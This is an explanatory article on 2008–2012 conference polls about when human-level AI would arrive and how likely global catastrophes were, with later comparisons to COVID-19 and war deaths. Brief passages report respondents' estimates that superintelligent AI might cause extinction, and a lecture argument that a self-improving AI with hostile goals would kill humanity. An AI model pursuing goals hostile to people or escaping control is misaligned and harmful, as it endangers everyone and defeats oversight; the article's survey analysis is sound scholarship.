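# Conference polls on the timing of human-level AI and on global catastrophe, 2008–2012

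## What these polls were and what came before them

Between 2008 and 2013, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere asked small groups, mostly conference participants, to estimate when machines would reach human-level intelligence and how likely various catastrophes were to kill very large numbers of people. Most of these were informal polls in which the organisers gave a questionnaire to whoever was present. They did not sample a wider population, train respondents in judging probabilities or go over the answers with them afterwards.

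The earliest of these polls took place in July 2008 at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), the programme covered topics ranging from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to nanotechnology, comets and supernovae. Participants received a form on which to give their best guess at the chance of different disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers but not the number of respondents, though an appendix plots each answer as a grey dot.

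The next poll concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the views of participants at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who pursue AGI directly. Two years after AGI-09, the Future of Humanity Institute polled participants at its own conference on machine intelligence, and *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the results. Two more polls followed. *AI Timeline Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2015), a catalogue by a research project on the future of AI, gives the number of respondents for both.

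| Exercise | Date and place | Organisers | Respondents | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Conference poll | 17–20 July 2008, Oxford | Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Future of Humanity Institute | Not stated | Chance of various disasters before 2100 |
| AGI-09 assessment | March 2009, Washington DC | Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel | 21 | Dates of four AI milestones; funding, technical approaches, possible harm |
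| Winter Intelligence poll | 16 January 2011, Oxford | Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Future of Humanity Institute | 35 | Date of human-level machine intelligence, its likely makers and consequences |
| AGI-11 poll | 2011, Mountain View, California | James Barrat and Ben Goertzel | 60 | Date of AGI |
| Survey of four groups | 2012–2013, online | Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom | 170 (72, 43, 29 and 26) | Date of high-level machine intelligence |

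### Probabilities, dates and medians

The figures in these polls are subjective probabilities, or dates based on them. A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person expects something, from 0% (certain that it will not happen) to 100% (certain that it will). It is a judgment, not a measured rate like the failure rate of a light bulb. A single event can rarely prove it wrong, since a person who gave 10% to something that then happened may still have judged well. One can, however, check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things they give 10% will happen.

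Several of the polls asked for three dates when they asked about timing. Suppose, for example, that an organiser asks five engineers for the years by which they think a planned railway tunnel has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having opened.

| Engineer | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
| Ben | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 |
| Carla | 2035 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Dev | 2040 | 2070 | 2150 |
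| Eva | 2028 | 2033 | never |
| *Median* | *2032* | *2040* | *2100* |

Ben's answers mean that he sees a 10% chance that the tunnel opens by 2032, a 40% chance that it opens between then and 2040, a 40% chance that it opens between 2040 and 2060, and a 10% chance that it opens later or never. 2040 is the year by which he thinks it as likely as not that trains will be running, not the year in which he predicts the tunnel will open. Eva is the most hopeful of the five about an early opening, but she puts the chance that the tunnel ever opens below 90%, perhaps because the money may run out.

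The median in each column is the middle answer when the five are put in order. Pollsters prefer it to the average because a single answer of "never" makes an average impossible and a single very distant year makes it much later. The first two dates in the bottom row of the table are Ben's and the third is Carla's, and no engineer holds that combination or could give reasons for it. The row also doesn't show how far the five disagree. Their 50% dates run from 2033 to 2070, but the median would still be 2040 if they ran from 2039 to 2041. Medians of probabilities can also combine different people's answers. The middle answer on nuclear war may come from one person and the middle answer on pandemics from another, so the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for the total.

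### Three earlier polls on the timing of AI

Older polls mostly asked only when something would happen, without asking for probabilities. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear how respondents interpret such a question. They may give the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening, but the wording does not require this.

The oldest poll in that catalogue dates from 1972, more than thirty years before the next. That June, Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, held a small conference on the social implications of machine intelligence at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Powell found Michie's questionnaire in the archives and describes it in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023). Michie gave participants two copies, one for the first day and one for the last, and asked how many years away machines with roughly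 adult human intelligence were, on a scale from five to fifty. He also asked about industrial spin-off, the effect on human culture and the risk of an eventual "take-over". He then sent the same form to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and later writers cite this second group's answers.

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, Michie (1973) reported the answers on timing only as a graph. According to AI Impacts, fewer than a third of respondents expected a computing system with adult human intelligence within 20 years, almost another third chose 50 years, and the rest put it later. The median was therefore 50 years, or 2022. About half of those who replied thought the risk of a takeover "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most also expected machine intelligence to enhance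 human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it wither. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that all one could do for the moment was record samples of subjective opinion.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, uses the poll to argue that AI researchers were not wildly optimistic by 1972, contrary to a common belief about early forecasts. The median answer of 50 years is longer than the thirty to forty years that most later polls produced, and almost three quarters of the 1972 answers had not yet been proved wrong when she wrote. The poll had 63 respondents, while the collection she compared it with contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. That collection consists of public statements, and people who make public statements tend to be more optimistic. Grace notes that the form seems to have offered only five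 possible answers, so a respondent who had 35 years in mind may have ticked 50. This makes the median uncertain by a decade or more, but gives little support to the view that the profession expected success within twenty years.

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports another survey from the same period as Michie's. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's replies before revising their own. The researchers described hypothetical AI products and asked when each would exist as a prototype, when it would be on the market, and whether it was desirable. Experts are less likely to interpret a question about a particular product in different ways than one about "adult human level", but their answers also provide less information about general intelligence.

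The AGI-09 researchers knew of two polls, both much more recent. The first was taken in 2006 at AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. A handpicked group of academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, answered seven questions. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the result for one of them, which asked how long it would take until computers could "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". Of the respondents, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. A year later Bruce Klein, a futurist entrepreneur, asked a single question online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", and received 888 responses. Most fell within the next half century, with a median between 2030 and 2050.

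Goertzel and colleagues say that both polls broadly agree with their own, since all three found significant numbers of informed people who think human-level AI is likely around the middle of the century. This is a fair description of Klein's survey but a generous one of AI@50, where 82% of respondents either placed human-level AI after 2056 or ruled it out, leaving at most 18% who expected it sooner.

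Part of the gap between the two polls may come from the wording. Simulating *every aspect* of human intelligence is a stricter requirement than surpassing it in performance. A respondent could expect machines to outdo people at all paid work and still answer "never" because he doubts that a computer could reproduce emotion, for example. Differences in who answered surely explain part of the gap too. Sandberg and Bostrom describe Klein's respondents as mostly AI optimists, and AI Impacts identify them only as acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast. Klein's poll drew more than forty times as many answers as the AGI-09 assessment, but the larger sample does not correct for a one-sided group of respondents.

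### Formal expert elicitation

By this time climate and energy researchers had been asking experts for numbers for decades, under stricter rules. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the main practitioners of expert elicitation, defines it in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process" in their own domain, often in the form of probability distributions. He warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) presents it as an addition to other evidence when a policy decision requires a judgement.

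One such study became the model for AGI-09. In *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Aerosol Forcing* (2006), Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith asked 24 atmospheric and climate scientists about aerosols, the fine particles that human activity puts into the air. These particles reflect sunlight and alter clouds, which offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases. How much they offset was among the largest uncertainties in climate science. Each scientist gave a probability distribution for the total effect and separate ones for its parts, such as the direct reflection of sunlight and the brightening of clouds. Splitting up the effect shows where experts disagree and lets the analyst check whether each expert's judgement of the whole fits their judgement of the parts.

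Later papers in the same tradition show how much work a formal protocol takes. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face. Every expert judged the same three scenarios, in which the warming influence on the climate levels off at different heights. When asked what contributed most to their uncertainty, all 14 named the response of clouds. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide for health researchers, draws on several existing protocols to set out seven steps. Most of the steps are preparation. The analysts work out which uncertainties matter, fix the scope, choose the experts, and design and prepare the session. They then elicit the judgements and, where it makes sense, combine them.

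A form circulated at a conference lacks several features of a formal study. The organiser of a formal study picks respondents for what they know, whereas a conference form reaches whichever attendees fill it in. Interviewers in a formal study warn experts about common errors of judgement, above all the tendency to state ranges that are too narrow. They commonly ask for the extremes before the best guess, because a person who starts from a best guess tends to stay too close to it. They can also ask experts for their reasons, and if an expert misreads a question or gives contradictory answers, they can correct the mistake on the spot. On a paper form, the mistake enters the data. A formal study also usually reports each expert's distribution separately, so readers can see the disagreement that a median hides.

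The AGI-09 assessment falls somewhere between the two. Baum and colleagues say they adapted their questionnaire from earlier elicitations, in particular the aerosol study. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they asked for a best estimate and for 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% dates, and added individual follow-up questions to the standard ones. The reports on the 2008 and 2011 Oxford polls call them informal and don't claim that they followed a protocol.

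Experts' answers about aerosol forcing are worth having because its strength is a physical quantity with a present value, which they spend their working lives measuring and modelling. A poll on human-level AI can borrow the form of an aerosol elicitation but lacks this advantage. AI Impacts suggest that the arrival date of human-level AI lies especially far from anyone's expertise, farther than a dam's completion date lies from the expertise of its designer. Even in climate research, the method has its doubters. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) raised the question in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?*, after the field had come to treat such studies as measures of what it knew.

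## The Oxford poll of July 2008: estimates of catastrophe before 2100

The Global Catastrophic Risk Conference ran from 17 to 20 July 2008 at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Nick Bostrom, the director of the Future of Humanity Institute, organised it with Milan Ćirković, an astronomer from Belgrade. They had just brought out *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays by experts. A post by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), describes the conference as a gathering of some of the book's authors. The conference website had a registration link, so other people probably attended too.

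In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the Future of Humanity Institute said that an influenza pandemic with 10 million deaths would count as a global catastrophe and an earthquake with 10,000 would not. The institute saw no need yet for a precise line between the two.

The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) describe 21 lectures. Joseph Cirincione, president of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works against nuclear proliferation, spoke on nuclear war, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman spoke on nuclear terrorism. The virologist John Oxford drew lessons from the 1918 influenza. David Morrison of NASA and the astronomer William Napier lectured on asteroids and comets. Dave Frame, a climate researcher at Oxford, discussed whether climate change could threaten humanity's existence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence,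 a research group in California, spoke on AI. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology spoke on molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products atom by atom. A few lectures dealt with how people think about disaster, including Steve Rayner's on why some groups find prophecies of doom more credible than others do.

The speakers were mostly reassuring about the familiar dangers. Michael Brooks (2008) reports in *The end of the world is not nigh*, a *New Scientist* article, that Cirincione thought the threat of nuclear war was lower than at any time in the previous 15 years. Morrison said that no asteroid remotely like the one that ended the Cretaceous period was still out there. Brooks put nanotechnology and AI among the threats that nobody could yet quantify, but the participants who filled in the questionnaire gave numerical estimates for both.

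### The questionnaire and the answers

Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents for their best guess at the chance of each of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, at three levels of harm, and at the overall chance of human extinction by then. The median answers follow.

| Risk | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
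| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic (single biggest) | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotech accident (single biggest) | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic (single biggest) | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
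| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

A disaster that kills everyone also kills more than a billion people, and one that kills a billion also kills more than a million. A consistent respondent's numbers therefore stay level or fall from left to right. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives that respondent's estimate of the chance that AI kills between a million and a billion people.

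For wars, nuclear terrorism and AI, respondents considered the total number killed up to 2100, but for pandemics and nanotech accidents they considered only the single worst event. Twenty wars that killed 50,000 people each would therefore reach the first threshold, while twenty pandemics of the same size would not. This difference in wording may explain some of the gap between 98% for wars and 60% for natural pandemics. It matters less for extinction, because extinction can happen only once.

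Most of the estimated extinction risk came from technologies that did not exist in 2008. The two nanotech rows and the AI row account for 10.5 of the 17.6 percentage points in the extinction column, or about 60%. Natural pandemics account for only 0.05 points. War is as familiar a danger as disease, but its median was 4%, close to the 5% for AI and for nanotech weapons, perhaps because respondents were thinking of future weapons.

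Their ranking agrees with Ronald Bailey's report from the conference in Reason, *The End of Humanity*. Bailey, whose travel costs the institute paid, wrote that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism did not regard either as a threat to the survival of the species. By his account, AI and nanotechnology were such threats. The respondents gave nuclear terrorism almost no chance of ending humanity but put nuclear war at 1%. One possible reason for the higher figure is recent research on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Sandberg wrote in a blog post four days after the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), that this research was renewing concern about nuclear war.

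### Adding up the extinction estimates

The eight extinction medians sum to 17.58%. For one person's estimates, adding is the right method if each number is the chance that humanity dies out from that cause and no other, because the causes then exclude one another. A respondent might instead have pictured each danger separately and asked whether it would be enough to end the species. Two such dangers could both occur, and a simple sum would count that case twice. If the dangers are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the method is to multiply the chances of escaping each one and subtract the result from 1:

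1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.164

This gives 16.4%. Both results are below the 19% that respondents gave for extinction from any cause, but the respondents were not necessarily inconsistent.

One reason is that the medians for individual risks need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three people each expect a 30% chance of extinction, the first entirely from AI, the second entirely from nanotech weapons and the third entirely from an engineered pandemic. Each risk receives one answer of 30% and two of zero, so all three medians are zero and so is their sum. The median for the total is 30%, even though every respondent is consistent. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, make the same point about multiplying medians. Multiplying a group's median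 probability that superintelligence arrives by its median probability of extinction given that arrival can produce a result that differs substantially from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence.

The rows also overlap. Victims of a nuclear war belong in both the nuclear war row and the row for all wars, and without the nuclear row the sum falls to 16.58%. A war fought with nanotech weapons or an engineered virus would also belong in two rows, though it is impossible to say how much of each estimate to remove. The median for nanotech weapons (5%) is higher than the median for all wars (4%), which suggests either that respondents did not treat these weapons purely as weapons of war or that the two medians came from different people.

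Risks missing from the list have the opposite effect. The list omits climate change and asteroids, although each had its own lecture. Brooks writes that the organisers meant to leave aside slow disasters such as climate change and famine, which may explain why climate change is missing. Including the two risks would probably have added little to the extinction column. Morrison's survey had already found more than 80% of the most dangerous near-Earth asteroids, and Sandberg wrote after the conference that climate change was far "milder" than most of the disasters under discussion, though he did not rule out a radical change of climate. Omitting climate change matters more for the estimates of a million deaths, because droughts and failed harvests could kill that many people without coming close to causing extinction.

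A respondent's total could also include dangers that nobody had yet thought of. Sandberg counted these among the conference's main concerns, alongside bioweapons, nanoweapons and superintelligence. He argued that if disasters explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations, they must be very large, and hard to predict even for a civilisation that suspects they exist. Medians can't be meaningfully added or subtracted, so the 2.4 points between 16.58 and 19 are not the respondents' estimate for everything off the list. The 19% is the median answer to a separate question, although the forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* describes it as what the risks give "taken together".

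The 19% is easier to compare with other figures as a yearly rate. A 19% chance of extinction leaves an 81% chance of survival over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100. If the risk were the same every year, the yearly chance of survival would be the 92nd root of 0.81, and the yearly risk would be

1 − 0.81^(1/92) ≈ 0.0023

or 0.23%, about one in 430. This is more than twice the 0.1% a year that, as the same forum post notes, the Stern Review of 2006 assumed in its calculations on the economics of climate change.

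The respondents probably did not think the risk was the same every year. Sandberg described the main dangers as improbable at the time but likely to grow. If there were no risk until 2040 and a constant risk for the remaining 60 years, the annual risk in those years would have to be about 0.35% to produce the same total. The poll results cannot distinguish a constant risk from a rising one, because Sandberg and Bostrom asked about only one date.

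### Artificial intelligence compared with natural pandemics

For superintelligent AI, the median estimate is 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction. For natural pandemics, the median is 5% for a billion deaths and 0.05% for extinction, a hundredfold difference. The ratios for the other risks lie between these two. The extinction median is half the billion-death median for nanotech weapons and nanotech accidents, a fifth for engineered pandemics and a tenth for nuclear war.

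The AI row suggests a view that a machine able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his lecture. According to Reason, he expected an AI with access to its own source code to improve itself rapidly, and thought that if its goals were hostile to human life, there would be no final battle and nowhere to hide. Humanity would get only one attempt at making such a machine safe because, he said, "Failure kills you immediately". Diseases are different because people vary in their resistance and in how easily an infection can reach them. The economist Robin Hanson argued in his lecture that where resistance varies widely, a few people may survive even an extreme disaster, and that special sanctuaries could improve their chances of rebuilding society.

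The median probability of AI killing at least a million people is 10%, twice the figure for a billion. Many respondents apparently thought an AI disaster could be very large but stop well short of extinction.

For a single respondent, dividing the extinction answer by the billion-death answer gives a conditional probability, here the chance of extinction if AI kills a billion people. This doesn't work for group medians, so the two figures of 5% don't show that respondents thought extinction certain once AI had killed a billion people. An example with three invented respondents shows why.

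| Respondent | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Chance of extinction if a billion die |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 0.04% | 1% |
| Second | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Third | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| *Median* | *5%* | *5%* | *10%* |

The first two medians are the same as in the Oxford poll. Yet only the second respondent thinks a billion deaths would mean extinction, and the other two think humanity would very probably survive. To learn what the actual participants thought, we would have to divide each person's answers first and then take the median. Readers cannot do this from the dots in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix, because they cannot match a person's dot in one column with the same person's dot in the next.

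The same reservation applies to the natural pandemic row, but evidence from outside the poll supports the pattern there. The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people, while the great majority of humanity survived. Superintelligent AI has no comparable precedent, so the table is at most a clue to what some participants thought.

### Blank answers, biases and missing details

Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Their first reason is that they left out blank answers, although some participants may have left a blank because they thought the chance was zero. For example, if five people answer a question with 1%, 2%, 5%, 5% and 10% and four leave it blank, the median of the five answers is 5%. If the four blanks stood for zero, the median of all nine would be 1%. Counting blanks as zeros can never raise a median, so this error could only make the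 published figures too high. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report how many blanks there were in each row.

Their second reason is bias, and they name two kinds. Unpacking bias is the tendency to judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. A traveller may put the chance of a late train at 10%, but give figures that add up to 25% when asked separately about signal faults, staff shortages, bad weather and other causes. The poll's list of eight risks could have had a similar effect. If the bias were obvious, the estimates for the separate risks would add up to more than the estimate for the total, but the medians add up to slightly less. This is only weak evidence against the bias, because a participant who added up the rows to get the total would have carried any exaggeration into it. A list can also draw attention away from risks it omits, in this case climate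 change and asteroids.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Participants heard plenty of examples at this conference. Cirincione described how, in 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American attack and President Yeltsin had to overrule their advice to launch. Ackerman cited one expert's estimate of a 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. After hearing such things, participants may well have given higher numbers than they would have a month earlier. But several speakers had warned them about these errors, and others had told them that the danger was falling.

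Sandberg and Bostrom also mention optimism and pessimism. Sandberg was blunter in his blog post, writing that simply having people estimate likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". Mixing up probability with concern may matter most in a poll of this kind. Someone who has devoted a career to a neglected danger may write 5% partly to say that it deserves attention, and a one-off questionnaire would not reveal this.

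In a lecture, Sandberg, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Toby Ord argued that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an outcome only if the calculation is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated risk, the result is suspect. This matters most for the smallest numbers in the table, such as the 0.05% for extinction by a natural pandemic. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that estimate is wrong, and the true risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.1%, twice the original figure. The same chance of error would hardly change an estimate of 5%. Participants filled in the form during a conference and presumably did no calculation, so the two smallest extinction medians are best read only as "very unlikely".

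Beard and colleagues also warn that people polled at any conference may influence one another. Averaging many opinions improves accuracy when people judge independently, because their errors then tend to cancel out. In a close-knit field, even anonymous replies from home might not be independent. If everyone has accepted the same mistaken argument, adding more respondents does not correct it.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not report the number of respondents, their fields, or the exact form of the questionnaire. Without the number, readers cannot tell how far a few more replies might have moved a median. Without the fields, they cannot check whether the 5% for nanotech weapons came from people who knew the technology well, had just heard a lecture about it, or advocated it. The wording and order of the questions would show whether participants gave the overall risk before or after the separate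 ones, and whether the form explained terms such as "superintelligent AI". Sandberg and Bostrom also do not say on which day participants filled it in, so readers can only guess how much the lectures influenced the answers.

On 21 July, the day after the conference closed, many of its participants met civil servants in Oxford for a workshop on government policy. One of the workshop's recommendations, listed in Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), was that governments should assess catastrophic risks with methods such as prediction markets (in which people bet on outcomes), Delphi studies and peer review, and should watch for distortions from institutional agendas and cognitive biases. The conference poll had used neither a prediction market nor a Delphi procedure.

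### Risks and policies that respondents added

Sandberg and Bostrom invited participants to name risks missing from their list, which they had not intended to cover all the biggest ones. Several participants named a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, resource shortages or ecological breakdown, and "other risks", which ranged from specific threats to unknowable ones. Suggestions made only once included asteroid and comet impacts, electromagnetic pulses, genocide, badly managed crises, contamination from returning space probes, and high-tech attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems. Someone also listed physics research, although Sandberg had the impression that nobody at the conference took physics disasters seriously.

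The table measures harm in deaths, which is a poor measure of the harm a world government could do. A lasting global dictatorship might kill few people and still be among the worst outcomes a respondent could imagine. Treder had warned in his lecture that nanotechnology could lead to such a dictatorship.

The questionnaire also had space for advice to policymakers. Several participants wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten humanity's survival. They also wanted smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and weapons that are harder to launch by accident. Some proposed international regulation of biotechnology, or a body to study catastrophic risk on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Participants showed wide interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology and in early warning systems for asteroids and for people trying to obtain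 weapons of mass destruction. Other proposals were research on computer security, refuges, changes in energy use, and preparation for whole categories of disaster instead of one type at a time.

Some of this advice closely resembles the speakers' recommendations. Potter urged governments to eliminate civilian use of highly enriched uranium and to allow more time for decisions before a nuclear launch, and Hanson had spoken about refuges. Either the lectures shaped the answers or the speakers filled in the form themselves, and in both cases there were fewer independent opinions than forms.

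Some participants advised governments not to fund nanotechnology, AI or the enhancement of human cognition. Others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop these technologies first, learn their dangers and be able to use them against other catastrophes.

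## The 2008 estimates and what has happened since

By October 2026, a little over 18 of the roughly 91 years covered by the Oxford questionnaire had passed. Of its eight kinds of disaster, war and a probably natural pandemic have each killed more than a million people since July 2008. None has killed a billion. The other estimates of a million deaths remain open, because those disasters could still happen before 2100.

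### COVID-19 and the 60% for a natural pandemic

Within a year of the conference, in the spring of 2009, a new H1N1 influenza virus spread from North America and caused a pandemic. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated the true toll at about 150,000 to 575,000, still well short of a million.

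COVID-19 killed far more people. Reported deaths passed a million in September 2020 and reached 5.4 million by the end of 2021, according to the South China Morning Post. Official reports miss many deaths, so the World Health Organization (WHO) also estimates excess deaths, which are deaths beyond those expected without the pandemic. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gives a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021. This includes people who died of other conditions because they could not get treatment. WHO's estimate is almost three times the reported total, but both are far above a million and far below a billion.

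History suggests that 60% was too low. In the century before 2008, three influenza pandemics probably killed a million people or more: about 50 million died in 1918–19, about 1.1 million in 1957–58 and about a million in 1968–69. AIDS had killed some 25 million by 2008. If such pandemics arrive at random at an average rate of four per century, the expected number in 91.5 years is 3.66, and the chance of at least one is

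1 − e^(−3.66) ≈ 0.97

or 97%. The tolls of 1957 and 1968 are uncertain and close to the threshold. Without them the rate falls to two per century and the chance to 84%. A rate of only one per century gives 60%, the participants' median.

Participants may have had reasons to expect fewer deaths than in the past, since vaccines, antiviral drugs and intensive care had all improved since 1918. But the world had more than twice as many people in 2008 as in 1957, so a disease had to kill a smaller share of them to reach a million deaths, and faster air travel could help it spread. These factors could justify a figure somewhat below 97%, but hardly one as low as 60%.

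COVID-19 is weaker evidence than the historical record because it is a single event. The chance of such a pandemic by October 2026 was about 17% at the constant yearly risk implied by the poll's 60% estimate. At the historical rate of four per century, it was about 52%, roughly three times as high.

Read literally, this question was settled long before COVID-19, because AIDS was killing close to two million people a year when the conference met and would have passed the threshold within months. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say whether pandemics already under way counted. A median of 60% suggests that most participants had a new disease in mind.

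### The origin of COVID-19

Whether COVID-19 counts as a natural pandemic depends on where the virus came from. In June 2025 an expert group convened by WHO concluded that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied information the group had requested. In January of that year the CIA had said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. American intelligence agencies broadly agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon, and most think nobody engineered it.

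If the virus passed from an animal to people outside a laboratory, the question about natural pandemics is settled. If researchers altered the virus and it then escaped, the pandemic counts as engineered, which participants gave a 30% chance. The pandemic is harder to classify if researchers collected a virus that had evolved in bats and accidentally released it unaltered. Nobody would have engineered the virus, but the pandemic would not have happened in that way without human action. The questionnaire separated nanotech weapons from nanotech accidents but made no such distinction for disease.

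One way around the dispute is to ask about pandemics of any origin. For someone who gave 60% to a natural pandemic and 30% to an engineered one, and who thought the two independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72

or 72%. This is only an illustration, because the two medians may come from different people. Still, COVID-19 settles the combined question wherever the virus came from, and 72% is also below what the historical record would support.

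### Deaths in war since July 2008

The most widely used count of war deaths comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. It covers three kinds of organised violence: conflicts involving at least one state, conflicts between groups such as rebels or drug cartels, and attacks on civilians by states or organised groups. The data include a conflict if it kills at least 25 people in a year.

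Adding up the yearly figures shows roughly when the total passed a million. For 2009–2014, averages from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, come to 73,000 deaths a year, based on UCDP data. In *Organized violence, 1989–2018 and peace agreements*, Pettersson, Högbladh and Öberg report almost 76,000 deaths in 2018, 20% fewer than in 2017 and 43% fewer than in 2014. Deaths fell every year from 2014 to 2018, so the totals for 2015 and 2016 must each be between about 95,000 and 133,000.

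The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Uppsala University's *Downward trend broken in 2020* and UCDP's *Number of Deaths*. The 2022 figure comes from Poleg's chart in *Deaths in Organized Violence*. For 2023, *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* gives a figure only for conflicts involving states, so it is a minimum for all three kinds combined. The figures for the last two years come from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, and Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026).

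| Period | Deaths in organised violence | Total since January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2014 | 438,000 | 438,000 |
| 2015–2016 | 190,000–266,000 | 628,000–704,000 |
| 2017 | 95,000 | 723,000–799,000 |
| 2018 | 76,000 | 799,000–875,000 |
| 2019 | about 75,000 | 874,000–950,000 |
| 2020 | 80,000 | 954,000–1,030,000 |
| 2021 | 119,000 | 1,073,000–1,149,000 |
| 2022 | 317,000 | 1,390,000–1,466,000 |
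| 2023 | at least 122,500 | 1,512,500–1,588,500 |
| 2024 | 188,000 | 1,700,500–1,776,500 |
| 2025 | 245,000 | 1,945,500–2,021,500 |

The total passed a million in 2020 or 2021 and had reached about two million by the end of 2025. The table leaves out the second half of 2008 and later corrections for the war in Ethiopia, which added around 19,000 deaths for 2020 and 115,000 for 2021. Both omissions make it somewhat more likely that the total passed a million in 2020.

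Some readers may not count massacres of civilians or fights between drug cartels as war. Conflicts involving a state killed about 360,000 people in 2009–2014, based on SIPRI's averages, and at least another 254,000 in 2015–2018, according to Pettersson and colleagues. They killed nearly 277,000 more in 2022. Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict Trends* that such conflicts killed more people in 2021 than in 2025, when they killed 153,000. Deaths in these years alone add up to more than a million, so the total for conflicts involving a state had passed the threshold by the end of 2022 at the latest.

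The true toll is higher. Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts based on where they occurred, 1989-2025* (2026) notes that the data exclude deaths from disease and starvation caused by conflict, which can far outnumber deaths in the fighting. Even violent deaths are hard to count in a large war. Sollenberg and Wallensteen, in *Patterns of organized violence, 2004–13*, call UCDP's figures for Syria in 2012 and 2013 an uncertain minimum, because the violence had become so widespread that reports were no longer a reliable guide to who was fighting or how many had died. The United Nations stopped updating its own toll in July 2013.

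The participants were right about war, but the question was easy. Organised violence killed about 30,000 people in 2004, a quiet year by recent standards. At that rate the total would pass a million in about 33 years and reach about 2.7 million by 2100. A person with no special knowledge of war could have done this multiplication and answered 98%, so the result is poor evidence of forecasting skill.

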